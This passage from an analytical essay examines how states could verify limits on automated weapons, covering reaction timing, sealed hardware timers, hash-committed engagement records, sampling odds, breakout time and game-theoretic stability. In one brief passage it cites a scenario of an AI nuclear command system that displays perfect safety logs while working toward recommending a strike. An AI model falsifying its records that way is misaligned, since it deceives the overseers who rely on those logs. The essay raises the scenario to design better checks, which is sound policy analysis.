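A state can also time a rival's reactions during ordinary encounters, without the rival's cooperation. Altmann lists reactions that seem too fast for a human among the signs of a possible violation. Another sign is an attacking swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could plausibly control.

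Suppose warships may not aim a targeting radar at an aircraft until an officer has studied the evidence for 30 seconds. A pilot can't reliably check compliance by timing how long after the aircraft rises above the horizon its sensors pick up the radar beam, because the pilot doesn't know when the officer began studying the evidence. Even if the beam arrives after two seconds, the ship could have complied, since another ship may have reported the aircraft ten minutes earlier and the officer could have approved the action before it appeared. A ship that notices the aircraft only at second 25 and aims its radar at second 32 breaks the rule, because the officer had at most seven seconds, but the pilot measures 32.

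Return fire gives better evidence because the observer knows when it fired its own shell. If the other side's battery fires back ten seconds later, it cannot have waited 60 seconds after detecting that shell. The only innocent explanation is that it was about to fire for some other reason.

Software can also be made to look like an officer who is thinking, by having it pause for 30 to 50 seconds and vary the delay at random. Reaction times are therefore weak evidence of whether a person made the decision, as a rule requiring a human checkpoint would demand. They can still help to check a rule that requires only a minimum delay, because software that waits long enough complies with it, or a rule that caps the rate of actions.

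Timing a rival's machines requires encounters to observe, and peacetime encounters may not reveal a faster setting that a state is saving for war. States might be tempted to provoke a rival's machines in order to time them, which could cause the kind of incident the limit was meant to prevent. An agreement could schedule test flights instead, but the rival would then know when it had to comply.

### Inspecting a lock instead of the code

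A hardware interlock is a physical part that stops a machine from acting until a condition is met. In a battery that returns fire across a border, it could be a sealed box in the firing cable. When the software sends a command to fire, a timer in the box delays the connection to the launcher by 60 seconds. Changing the software would not shorten the delay.

Inspectors could send a test signal, time the response and check that no other cable leads to the launcher. They would learn nothing about how the battery recognises targets, so the trade-off between transparency and security would be much milder than it is for software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest a related approach, in which states would build permitted behaviour into read-only memory or specialised chips.

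The box can fail in several ways. A technician could run a wire around it after the inspectors leave, so it needs a seal that shows tampering. If the lock requires a human to turn a key, a small motor could turn it. The state may also have launchers that the inspectors don't know about. The box also works poorly on a launcher that can shoot down incoming missiles. Interceptions have to be exempt from the delay, so the box needs a signal that identifies the type of each shot, and if software sends that signal, it can label every shot an interception.

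Rivals might not trust each other's boxes. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss this problem for tamper-resistant processors that would monitor AI chips. In one of their designs, everything passes through two processors, one from each bloc, and the device locks if the processors' outputs differ. They warn that, in another arrangement, one bloc could plant a flaw that lets it restrict the other's chips. A battery's owner would worry about this even more, because a hidden flaw in the rival's part might keep the launcher locked during a war.

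Each side might more readily accept building its own boxes and letting the other take away a random sample to dismantle. For chips, Aarne and Petrie calculate that if a cheater slips 1,000 tampered chips into production and testers examine one chip in every thousand, the testers have a 63% chance of examining at least one tampered chip.

Lamberth and Scharre also mention devices that would monitor a weapon continuously and alert inspectors to any change in its software. These would cover the time between inspections, but a routine update just before a conflict could look like preparation for an attack.

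### Sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether a human had controlled an attack. Their method uses a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, while changing a single character gives a different one, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. The procedure would go roughly like this:

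1. During an attack, the state's system records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible.
2. A "glass box" at the console, so called because everyone knows how it works, stores the hash of this record and the time of the command to fire.
3. An international organisation collects the hashes and times. The state keeps the records themselves.
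4. Months later, the organisation asks for the record of a particular attack.
5. It computes the hash of the file it receives. If the two codes match, the state has not altered the record since the glass box stored its hash.

Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the state has fixed its version of events before it knows whether anyone will ask. The hashes alone reveal nothing useful about the attack. If the records were short forms with only a few possible entries, a rival could hash every possible form and look for a match, so the state would have to add a long random number to each form before hashing it. Video recordings vary too much for a rival to guess them this way.

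A second glass box, on the weapon, would detect the launch and store its time, which must be later than the command from the console. These two times would be well suited to checking a tempo limit. If the console also recorded when the evidence appeared on the screen, the organisation could check how long the operator had to consider it.

Altmann thinks the scheme would cost very little compared with the weapons, since armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks and hashing software is widely used. He expects the organisation to wait several months before requesting a record, though probably not much more than a year, so that its contents are no longer useful in the fighting. An investigation that late cannot stop a minute-long exchange between machines.

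A matching hash also doesn't prove that the original record was true. A state could stage the video, or an officer could lend someone else the key. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. The log could also be wrong if AI software writes it. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that displays perfect safety logs while it works towards recommending a strike. A glass box should therefore take its times directly from the button and the launcher, not from the software's log.

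A hash also doesn't prove that the set of records is complete. Numbering the hashes would expose a deleted entry, but not an attack from a weapon that never had a glass box. The best check on completeness is the other side's own information. An army that comes under fire knows roughly when and where the shells landed, and it can ask for the hash for each attack. If there is none, the attacking state has broken the recording rule, whether or not an officer approved the shot. This doesn't work for attacks that the victim doesn't notice or can't trace.

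### How many records to open

An organisation that holds all the hashes can choose records at random, and the state cannot prepare only the good ones. Suppose a state has sealed 10,000 records in a year, and 2% of its actions skipped the checkpoint. The chance that one randomly chosen record is clean is 0.98, so the chance that 100 are all clean is about 0.98^100, or 13%. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

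1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Opening 150 records would raise this to about 95%. The state would still keep more than 98% of its records secret, which makes the method attractive to states that worry about espionage.

The calculation assumes that the state recorded every action and that each record shows whether someone skipped the checkpoint. If the 200 offending actions were never recorded, the inspectors will find none of them even if they open every file. If only half were recorded, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 records falls from 87% to about 64%.

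Random sampling is also likely to miss rare violations. A state might follow the rule all year except during one tense hour, possibly the only one that matters, when its machines take 20 actions without approval. Those are 0.2% of the 10,000 actions, so a random sample of 100 records would include any of them only about 18% of the time. Altmann therefore allows for challenges as well as random selection, so that a rival could ask for the records of the hour it was worried about.

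One bad record may result from a failed screen or an officer pressing a button by mistake, rather than from cheating. The parties should agree beforehand how many such cases they will treat as faults and what evidence each side must then provide.

### Research on verifying AI agreements

Most verification research from 2025 and 2026 is about checking what companies and states do with AI in large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, in three groups: security features inside AI chips, outside devices that monitor the chips, and information from people. Each would have to confirm that the declared uses of the chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Sealed engagement records raise the same two problems, and a hash helps only with checking what has been declared.

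Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could offer some assurance with little preparation, though how much assurance is unclear. Without substantial progress on the technical methods, they expect a determined state could get around them, because engineers have yet to build or test many of the devices.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic. It concludes that states could probably verify many agreements, even if they needed to do so very soon, given enough political will and some participation by the inspected countries. One difficulty it identifies is working out what a chip is being used for when its owner wants to hide that use.

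*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record traffic into and out of a group of AI chips so that it could be checked later. The gateway is a schematic design, not a tested product.

These tools mostly don't fit deployed weapons. Baker and colleagues consider rules for thousands of AI chips running for months, whereas a drone may carry one small processor and fly for an hour. A gateway could in theory record when a data centre sends targets to commanders, but armed forces would be very reluctant to let a rival connect anything to that network.

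| Method | How far along it is | Use for deployed weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and observed exercises | States have used them for conventional forces | Yes, but the owner can prepare |
| Timing reactions | Possible with existing sensors | Yes, for delays and rates |
| Hardware interlocks | Simple locks exist, but rivals would need a design they both trust | Yes, where inspectors have access |
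| Sealed records | Hashing is routine, but the full scheme is a concept | Yes, its authors designed it for them |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Available now | Yes, with uncertain results |
| Monitoring devices for AI chips | Mostly designs and open research problems | Very little |
| Security features inside AI chips | Some are common, but not secure enough against a hostile state | Very little at present |

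### Nuclear launch

Inspectors would have almost no evidence to sample when checking a rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch. States have no nuclear attacks to record, and inspectors need to check compliance before one happens. The lack of attacks also means they have no reaction times to measure.

States could show each other the last step of a launch, for example by opening a retired launch centre and demonstrating that the missile cannot leave until two officers turn their keys. This would help show compliance with a narrow reading of the Lima sentence, but the visitors would learn nothing about the software that warns the leader and draws up the options. They also could not be sure that the centres in use work the same way.

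The trade-off is especially severe for nuclear command systems. A rival that understood how orders reach the missiles might find a way to block them, and the owner could no longer count on being able to retaliate. Vaynman and Volpe are optimistic about nuclear inspections because the technology is isolated from everything else, but this is truer of reactors and enrichment plants than of command systems. The Pentagon plans to connect its nuclear command system to a wider network for sharing data between its forces, as Fujimoto and Benz note. Inspectors who examined one part of such a network could learn about many others.

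For now, states would have to rely on declarations, intelligence and perhaps demonstrations of the final lock. These can help them check that a rival keeps a human in the decision, but not how long that person has to decide.

### Drones

Drones fall in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", so an agreement limiting drones' capabilities would be very hard to verify. A limit on how they behave in one border area is more promising. Drones act often enough to provide a sample of their behavior, the other side can see many of their attacks, and operators already record much of what happens.

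The two states could register every armed drone allowed in the zone and require a glass box on each. Any unregistered drone in the zone would then be a violation, and each side could check for a glass box in the wreckage of any drone it shot down. For weapons that destroy themselves when they attack, Altmann suggests sending the record to the control station just before impact. Jamming could interrupt that transmission, so the record of the attack may be lost.

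A state could also keep 5,000 cheap drones without glass-box recorders in a warehouse, and its rival would find out only when they took off. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, would therefore combine the records with routine inspections of factories, test sites and bases. They think national intelligence would reveal any forbidden activity large enough to be a serious strategic threat. That may be too hopeful for small drones, since civilian factories can make most of the parts.

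With these measures, two states could probably detect repeated violations in a limited area, though only after some of them had happened. They could not be confident about a single surprise attack. The scheme also needs testing, and Altmann himself says that researchers have not yet systematically studied how a state might cheat.

### Cyber operations

Computer networks measure time precisely. If state B's software disables a server in state A and ten of B's servers go down one second later, B has good reason to suspect that no officer in A approved the response. But B first has to know that A took them down. A criminal group may have attacked at the same moment, or a third state may have used computers in A to provoke a quarrel.

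Sealed records help less for cyber operations than for drones. A state can require its official cyber unit to record every action that leaves its network, perhaps through a gateway like the one proposed for AI data centres. But the unit can also run its software on rented computers in another country, where there is no gateway. Inspectors would also have no wreckage to examine and no count of weapons to compare with the records. A state that did nothing cannot prove it by opening all its files, because it cannot show that it has no others.

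Rivals would find it hard to accept inspections of the software they use to break into networks. These tools stop working once the other side knows which flaw they exploit, so showing one to an inspector may make it useless. Hardware interlocks don't solve this, since an ordinary computer can launch the attack.

Verifying a cyber limit would thus depend mainly on intelligence, and a state that catches its rival this way may not be able to say so. If B publishes files from inside A's network to prove that A's software acted without approval, A learns that B has been reading them and can shut B out. B may therefore keep quiet about the violation so that it can detect the next one.

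## How quickly could a party abandon a limit that exists only in software?

A state that catches its rival cheating needs enough time to respond before the rival's breakout time runs out. Breakout time is how long a party needs to go from compliance to a usable forbidden capability. It may be months for a nuclear programme but minutes for a battery whose delay is only a software setting, unless something else about the weapon or the army slows the change.

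### Iran's twelve months

Breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, was central to the debate about the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) puts it at two to three months before an interim deal in 2013. Iran then had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%, and enriching uranium to that level takes about nine-tenths of the work of enriching it to the 90% that a weapon needs.

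The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb to about a year. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. To go twice as fast, it would have needed roughly twice as many machines or better ones, and inspectors could count the machines and measure the stockpile. Outsiders also knew from more than a decade of inspection reports how well these centrifuges worked, and the United States reportedly ran a set of the same model to test its estimates. It could hardly test a rival's targeting software this way without a stolen copy.

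Even physical limits can erode. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in May 2019. Iran's breakout time had fallen to three or four months by December 2020, according to the Arms Control Association (2021), and to a week or less by November 2024, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran took the early steps openly and told inspectors about them in advance. A party to a tempo limit could shorten its breakout time in the same way, through steps that each seem too small to justify ending the agreement.

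Former US officials thought that once Iran had enough uranium for a bomb, building the weapon could take about another year. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put the whole process at two years. The Arms Control Association warns that breakout time measures what a state can do, not what it intends. In 2020 Iran's breakout time was shrinking, but the State Department had found no decision to build a weapon.

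### The breakout time of an automated system

For an automated system, breakout time can run from the decision to abandon the limit until enough units can operate without it to matter. It has four parts:

breakout time = time to change the software + time to test it + time to distribute it + time to train units to use it

A state can do some of this work before it decides to leave, so that work adds no time after the decision. It can also do two parts at once, or skip one and accept the risk.

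What counts as "enough units to matter" is a judgement. One battery that fires back without its 60-second delay doesn't change the balance on a border, but 200 might. The Arms Control Association makes a similar point about Iran, where a single untested bomb would have had limited value and making several would have taken longer.

### The stability condition

An agreement gives its parties time to react to cheating if:

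breakout time > time to detect + time to respond

People debating Iran's nuclear program used this reasoning but disagreed about the numbers. JINSA (2022), an American advocacy institute, thought the United States and its partners might struggle to detect and answer a dash for a bomb that took less than two months. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* put the danger threshold at about four weeks.

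In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development in which a leading country and a follower both stop developing more capable AI, but the follower may secretly continue. The leader stays ahead if it can detect this and restart its own programme in less time than the follower needs to catch up.

Whether the condition holds depends heavily on how a state can respond. It might pull its launchers out of range, which could take a day or two. If it can only drop the limit as well, and needs as long to do so as its rival did, the condition can never hold, because the rival keeps a lead equal to the time the state took to notice. Gan finds the same problem between countries of equal capability, where a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. In such cases, the agreement can survive only if a short lead is not decisive.

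### A hidden setting and a capability nobody built

Suppose a state has 200 batteries that return fire across a border after a 60-second delay. In the first case, its engineers wrote and tested a version without the delay before the agreement, and left it in the software as a hidden setting. Crews have already practised with it. In the second case, the state has never built a version that can return fire that quickly. All of these times are invented:

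| Step | Hidden setting | Never built |
|---|---|---|
| Change the software | 1 minute | 3 months |
| Test it | Already done | 4 months |
| Distribute it | 9 minutes | 1 month |
| Train units | Already done | 4 months |
| Breakout time | 10 minutes | 12 months |

The rival needs two days to move its launchers out of range. In the first case, it learns of the change only when a battery fires back sooner than the limit allows, and its analysts confirm this an hour after the switch. It therefore needs 49 hours from the switch to get its launchers out of range, but has only ten minutes. In the second case, it notices the test firings after five months and finishes moving its launchers two days later, almost seven months before the batteries are ready.

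The second breakout time is more than 50,000 times as long as the first, although both states have signed the same clause and their batteries may look identical. Breakout time also depends on the slowest remaining step. If crews had never practised with the hidden setting and needed three weeks to learn it, the rival would be safe as long as it noticed within 19 days. That assumes the state would wait until its crews were ready, but it might not, because they have little to do when firing is automatic.

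Closer monitoring can do little about the hidden setting. In Gan's model, with the payoffs he chose for illustration, a 32% chance of discovery within the available time is enough to deter cheating, though a state that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. If the available time is 12 months, monitors can reach 32% even if they take 31 months on average to find a violation. If it is ten minutes, they would have to find one within about 26 minutes on average, assuming the response takes no time.

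### What makes breakout slower

With a hardware interlock, a party has to do physical work to remove the limit. Suppose each of the 200 batteries has a sealed timer in its firing cable, and a team of technicians needs four hours to remove one. Ten teams working around the clock would need 80 hours. The rival needs 48 hours to move its launchers, so it has 32 hours to notice. Forty teams would need only 20 hours, which is less than the rival needs to move, so the number of trained technicians matters as much as the lock. The batteries are also freed gradually. Ten teams would have freed 60 by the end of the first day, which may already be enough for a surprise attack.

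Leaving out parts can delay a violation longer than locks can. Whatever its software, a drone can't attack by itself until somebody fits a camera and processor good enough to recognise a target. If a battery has no data link, a technician has to bring the update to it. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms could ban all small armed drones instead of only the autonomous ones. They propose this because it would be easier to verify, but it would also lengthen breakout time, since a violator would have to build drones and not just reprogram them.

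Testing takes time too, and a state that skips it takes a risk. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran, without a nuclear test, would have been "staking everything on the perfect performance of one untested system". An untested battery might fire at its own side's aircraft. That risk should deter a state that is carefully planning to gain an advantage in peacetime. It would do less to restrain a government that believes an attack is hours away, or one whose engineers have already tested the change in simulation.

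Doctrine and staffing take longer to change than software. Officers who have never planned an operation around automatic fire will probably use it badly at first. An army also has less reason to abandon its checkpoints if it keeps enough officers to run them. If it has cut those posts, perhaps because the software seemed to make them unnecessary, it may be unable to keep up in a crisis while observing the limit. Lamberth and Scharre note, in discussing bans on new weapons, that a capability is easier to give up before forces rely on it. A limit agreed early therefore has a better chance of preventing the fast version from being built.

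Limits on developing AI can be slower to abandon than limits on deployed weapons, because a country that wanted to train a forbidden model might first have to build a data centre. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a build time of about four months for the fastest frontier facility so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned one-gigawatt facility. Under a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a country that withdraws would give 12 months' notice. Its commentary suggests chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their approval, and switches with which the United States and China could permanently shut down each other's chip clusters.

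Armed forces are very unlikely to accept such a switch in a missile battery. A notice period is more realistic. It would help against a state that leaves openly but not against one that cheats, and a state that gives notice could spend the 12 months preparing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a similar problem with a fixed expiry date, because developers who expect no renewal can prepare for the limit to end.

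Slowing a rival's breakout can also create new targets. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling (2009) made this point in *A world without nuclear weapons?* about proposals to store nuclear warheads away from their missiles. An enemy could then disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the route between them. Similarly, if an army kept the parts needed to unlock its 200 batteries in one depot, an attacker could leave all of them locked by destroying that depot. Storing the parts with each battery avoids this but makes breakout quicker.

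### What makes it faster

Armies have good reason to update software over a network, because engineers can then repair a fault or add a new type of missile to the list of threats without visiting every unit. The same network can deliver a version of the software without the agreed delay. An agreement could require technicians to install updates by hand, which would slow the removal of the delay but also the repair of dangerous faults.

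AI that writes code mainly shortens the first step. If it did three months of programming in a week, the breakout time in the second case would fall from 12 months to a little over nine, because testing, distribution and training would still take nine months. The reduction is proportionally larger where those later steps are short, as they often are in cyber operations, because a cyber unit can test its tools on its own computers and needs to train only a few people.

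Breakout time can shrink while both sides comply. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up. That time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, although neither country's AI has visibly changed. Monitors who took ten months to detect cheating would be quick enough at the start but too late a year on. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but better programming tools and simulators could shorten breakout times under a tempo limit in much the same way. The parties would need to re-estimate them every year or so.

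The hardest problem is a fast mode that a state keeps for legitimate reasons. An exemption for intercepting incoming missiles makes a limit acceptable but also easier to abandon, because the state may already have fast software that it has tested and distributed, and crews who use it every day. To break out, it may only have to change the list of objects that the software is allowed to shoot at, which could be almost as quick as switching on a hidden setting.

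Limited missile range partly solves this problem. If the automatic mode controls only interceptors that can't reach the other side's launchers, a state gains little by changing the list of targets. But if one launcher fires both interceptors and offensive missiles, the rival has to assume that the automatic mode could fire either. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, distinguishes states that deliberately keep the ability to build nuclear weapons from those that have it as a by-product of civilian technology. A rival would find it difficult to draw a similar distinction between a fast mode kept for missile defence and one kept as a way out of the agreement.

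### If both sides can break out quickly

Some strategists have argued that quick breakout does little harm if both sides can do it. Ford traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for an international authority that would own the world's nuclear plants. Because the authority couldn't have defended a plant against its host country, the report proposed spreading the plants among the main powers. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could do the same, and the seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage".

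Later writers applied this to disarmament. Herman Kahn, a Cold War nuclear strategist, thought that a country able to rearm quickly could keep others from gaining by cheating on an arms treaty. In 1984 the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed abolishing nuclear weapons while keeping the means to rebuild them, so that "factory would deter factory". Under Michael Mazarr's 1997 version, states would partly dismantle their weapons but stay able to reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks.

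Two states with hidden settings are in a similar position. If each needs ten minutes to remove its delay, and state B notices an hour after state A starts, A's batteries are ready at minute 10 and B's at minute 70, which gives A an hour's advantage. If A can destroy only five of B's 200 launchers in that hour, it gains little and loses the agreement. If it can destroy 150, it gains a great deal, and B matches A too late.

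### A race to rearm

Schelling objected that states able to rearm quickly would race to do so in every crisis. He expected that in a world without nuclear weapons, a dozen or so countries would have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild them and would have already chosen targets in each other's nuclear facilities. Each government would have to assume that the others would start rebuilding as soon as war looked likely. The first to finish might use its few weapons to stop its rivals from finishing, or threaten to do so unless they gave up.

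For software, this means each army would have standing orders to remove its delay at the first sign that the other had done so, and a routine update could set off a false alarm. The equivalent of bombing a rival's weapons factory would be a cyberattack on the network that distributes its updates, which would leave the rival's batteries slow. To guard against this, each side might let local commanders remove the delay themselves. That would make matching more reliable, but would also let one frightened commander end the agreement.

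The race would also be much shorter. Schelling thought that India might need a few weeks or less to produce a weapon, and he saw a slim chance that governments would use that time to agree on small, inspected arsenals. A ten-minute race would leave no time for such an agreement. In an older passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, he considered weapons that can do decisive damage almost without warning at "the flip of a switch". The outcome of a crisis then depends on who first finds the suspense unbearable, and leaders who think the other side is about to give in to it have more reason to act first.

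However, a state usually gains less by removing a software limit than by acquiring nuclear weapons. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, points out that Schelling's argument rests on the seemingly limitless power of nuclear weapons, which would make them irresistible in a major crisis. A state that removes a 60-second delay can only fire its existing weapons a minute sooner, which may hardly matter against an enemy with well-hidden launchers.

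The argument for equal breakout therefore seems to hold where each side would quickly notice if the other abandoned the limit and could survive being second to do so. Dispersed batteries that fire back at each other across a border may meet both conditions. Schelling's reply is stronger where the first hour could decide the outcome, such as between two fleets within missile range or two cyber forces that can disable each other's networks. An agreement between such forces would have to slow breakout itself, and it would be safer if neither side had ever built the fast version than if both had only promised not to use it.

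Locks don't prevent the race entirely. If both sides needed 80 hours to remove their timers, then in a crisis each would watch the other's technicians and might be tempted to attack before they finished. Schelling described two conflicting ways to reduce this danger. Preparations could be discreet enough to alarm nobody, or visible enough that a rival can see when they are not happening. Locks on batteries suit the second approach better. If each side can see that the other's seals are still in place, neither has to remove its own as a precaution.

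## When is it in each side's interest to keep the limit?

A state that could remove its delays in ten minutes may still keep them for years if it expects to lose more than it gains by removing them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this is so. Rivals who meet only once often have reason to cheat, but those who expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep the limit, unless one surprise could decide the contest.

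### A single round

Suppose states A and B both have batteries that return fire across their border after a 60-second delay. Each state can keep the delay ("slow") or remove it ("fast"). Each cell of this table shows what the outcome is worth to A, then what it is worth to B. The numbers are invented.

| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slow | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A fast | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In standard game theory notation, a side that is fast while its rival is slow gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the slow side gets S = 0. Each side gets R = 3 if both are slow and P = 1 if both are fast.

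If B is slow, A gets 5 by going fast and 3 by staying slow. If B is fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by staying slow. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both stayed slow. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stay slow doesn't solve it because it doesn't change the payoffs.

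Planners may not consider the outcome in which both sides hold back. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did. It favoured building and did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

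### What accidents change

The payoffs in the table don't include accidents. Suppose accidents lower a state's payoff from going fast alone by 3 on average, because that state gets all the blame if one of its batteries shells a village by mistake. A would then get 2 from going fast alone, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. Any reduction of more than 2 has this effect. But if B goes fast, A still does better by going fast too, since it gets 1 instead of 0.

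This version is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each would rather eat stag than rabbit, but a hunter who expects another to run after a rabbit will chase one too. A's choice now depends on how likely it thinks B is to stay slow. If that probability is p, A gets 3p on average by staying slow and 2p + (1 − p) by going fast, so it should stay slow if p is above 50%.

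Now suppose that accidents happen only when both sides are fast, because their systems react to each other, and that they reduce each side's payoff by 3, to −2. Any reduction above 1 produces the game of chicken, named after drivers who race towards each other to see who swerves. If B is fast, A would rather stay slow and get 0, but if B is slow, A still gains by going fast, since 5 is more than 3. The danger of a flash war therefore doesn't by itself make rivals keep a limit, because each would like to break it first and leave the other to back down.

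| | Both being fast costs each less than 1 | Both being fast costs each more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Being fast alone costs less than 2 | Prisoner's dilemma: go fast whatever the rival does | Chicken: do the opposite of the rival |
| Being fast alone costs more than 2 | Stag hunt: do the same as the rival | Stay slow whatever the rival does |

A stag hunt requires that a side suffer more harm from being fast alone than from both sides being fast. Accidents by themselves are unlikely to produce one, because two fast sides run all the risks that one does, plus the risk of a chain reaction. Blame is more likely to produce one, because it falls mostly on whoever breaks an agreement first. If fast machines are too dangerous even for a state that uses them alone, that state should slow them down without waiting for an agreement.

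Chicken also rewards a side that can't turn back. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, imagines a box with a roulette wheel that might start a total war on any day, and that nobody can stop until the enemy gives in. He notes that the more automatic the device is, the less reason the enemy has to test its owner's nerve. A government playing chicken might therefore boast that nobody can switch off its fast mode, which works against the purpose of a tempo limit.

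### Playing the game every month

Real rivals face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose A and B play one round a month, and each follows a rule known as grim punishment, under which it stays slow until the other is caught being fast, then goes fast permanently. A state that cheats in one month gains T − R = 2. If it is caught, it loses R − P = 2 in every later month.

Whether this deters a state also depends on q, the chance that a month's cheating is discovered, and δ (delta), the weight the state puts on the next month. If δ = 0.9, ten points next month are worth nine points now. This weight is lower if leaders are impatient or think the relationship may soon end.

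Losing 2 points in every month from the next one on is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, and it happens with probability q. The state keeps the limit if this expected loss is at least as large as the 2 points it would gain. With letters in place of the numbers, the condition is:

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

With these payoffs, keeping the limit is in each side's interest only if δ is at least 1/(1 + q). If cheating is always detected (q = 1), 0.5 is enough. If it is detected only one time in ten (q = 0.1), δ must be about 0.91. The same minimum applies to a state that plans to cheat every month until it is caught, because each extra month brings the same gain and the same risk.

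A δ of 0.91 a month means a point a year from now is worth about a third of a point today. Most governments are probably at least that patient in quiet times, but one that expects a war soon may not be.

The result also depends on neither side knowing when the last round will be. If the agreement expired for good after 12 months, neither side could punish cheating in month 12, so both would cheat then. Since cheating in month 11 could not make month 12 any worse, both would cheat in month 11 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

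### When one surprise is enough

The threat of punishment deters cheating only if the victim can still punish after being cheated. Suppose δ is 0.95. If both sides keep the limit permanently, A's payoff is worth 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60 points. If A cheats and is certain to be caught, it gets 5 points now and 1 a month afterwards, which is worth 24, so A should keep the limit.

Now suppose that removing the delay lets A destroy most of B's launchers before B can react, and that A then gets 5 points every month from then on, which is worth 100. If the attempt succeeds with probability v and otherwise leaves A with 24, A gains by cheating when 100v + 24(1 − v) is more than 60, or when v is above 47%. Patience hardly helps, because even a state that valued the distant future almost as much as the present would attack once its chance of success passed 50%. Detection helps only if it comes before the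 attack. A real war would also harm A even if A won, so the true threshold is probably higher.

A good record of keeping the limit is weak reassurance in such a contest. Axelrod (1979) modelled the choice between using a means of surprise now, which may reveal it, and saving it for a more important occasion. A state with a hidden fast setting might likewise leave it unused through ten border clashes and save it for a war. Axelrod also concluded that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large.

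### Going fast out of fear

States that want nothing from each other may also break a limit. Jervis describes the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself leave others less safe. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Similarly, if A removes its delay to protect its launchers from B's shells, B's crews have a minute less to get away after firing.

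Jervis thinks this dilemma is driven mainly by the fear of being exploited. In the stag hunt above, A needed to be 50% sure that B would stay slow. If A would lose most of its launchers by being slow alone, so that S is −4 instead of 0, it must be at least 83% sure. States that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what the other side does. After the Napoleonic Wars, for example, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because it was an island. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor's intentions were clear.

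Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides' fears of being attacked can reinforce each other until one of them attacks. He gives the example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

Schelling's first model is fairly comforting. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by mistake. Both hold back as long as this chance is less than 1 minus the value of a successful surprise attack, which here means below 50%. Worrying about the other side's worries gives neither side a further reason to attack, because each can see that the other has no good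 reason to strike first. If a successful surprise attack were worth 0.9, however, they would hold back only if the chance were below 10%.

Fears do build on each other when a side responds to danger by reacting more readily. In Schelling's second model, a warning system can miss an attack or mistake a seagull for an aircraft. A side that feels threatened requires less evidence before it retaliates, so it responds to more real attacks but also to more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which may then require less evidence too.

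Suppose that each side would have a 2% chance of firing by mistake in a given year if it felt perfectly safe, and that this chance rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point in the other side's chance. Both sides would settle at 4%. If the increase were 0.9 points instead, they would settle at 20%, and if it were a full point or more, the chances would keep growing.

A minimum delay limits this kind of reaction. Schelling considered an agreement to make warning systems less sensitive, with both sides accepting a higher chance of missing an attack in return for fewer false alarms. Both could gain, but he saw a problem with enforcement. Much depends on how long each side will wait to be "sure", and the other side may be unable to observe this. A breach would either have no effect or lead to war, and once war began it would be too late to claim damages.

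### Unequal sides

The table gives A and B the same payoffs, but real rivals rarely have equal forces or software. If A's software is much better, A may do quite well when both sides are fast. Suppose its payoff in that case is 2.5 instead of 1. Even if B detects every violation, A now needs a δ of at least 0.8 to keep the limit, because it has little to lose from a race. If A's payoff from a race were 3 or more, keeping the limit would not be in its interest, however patient it was.

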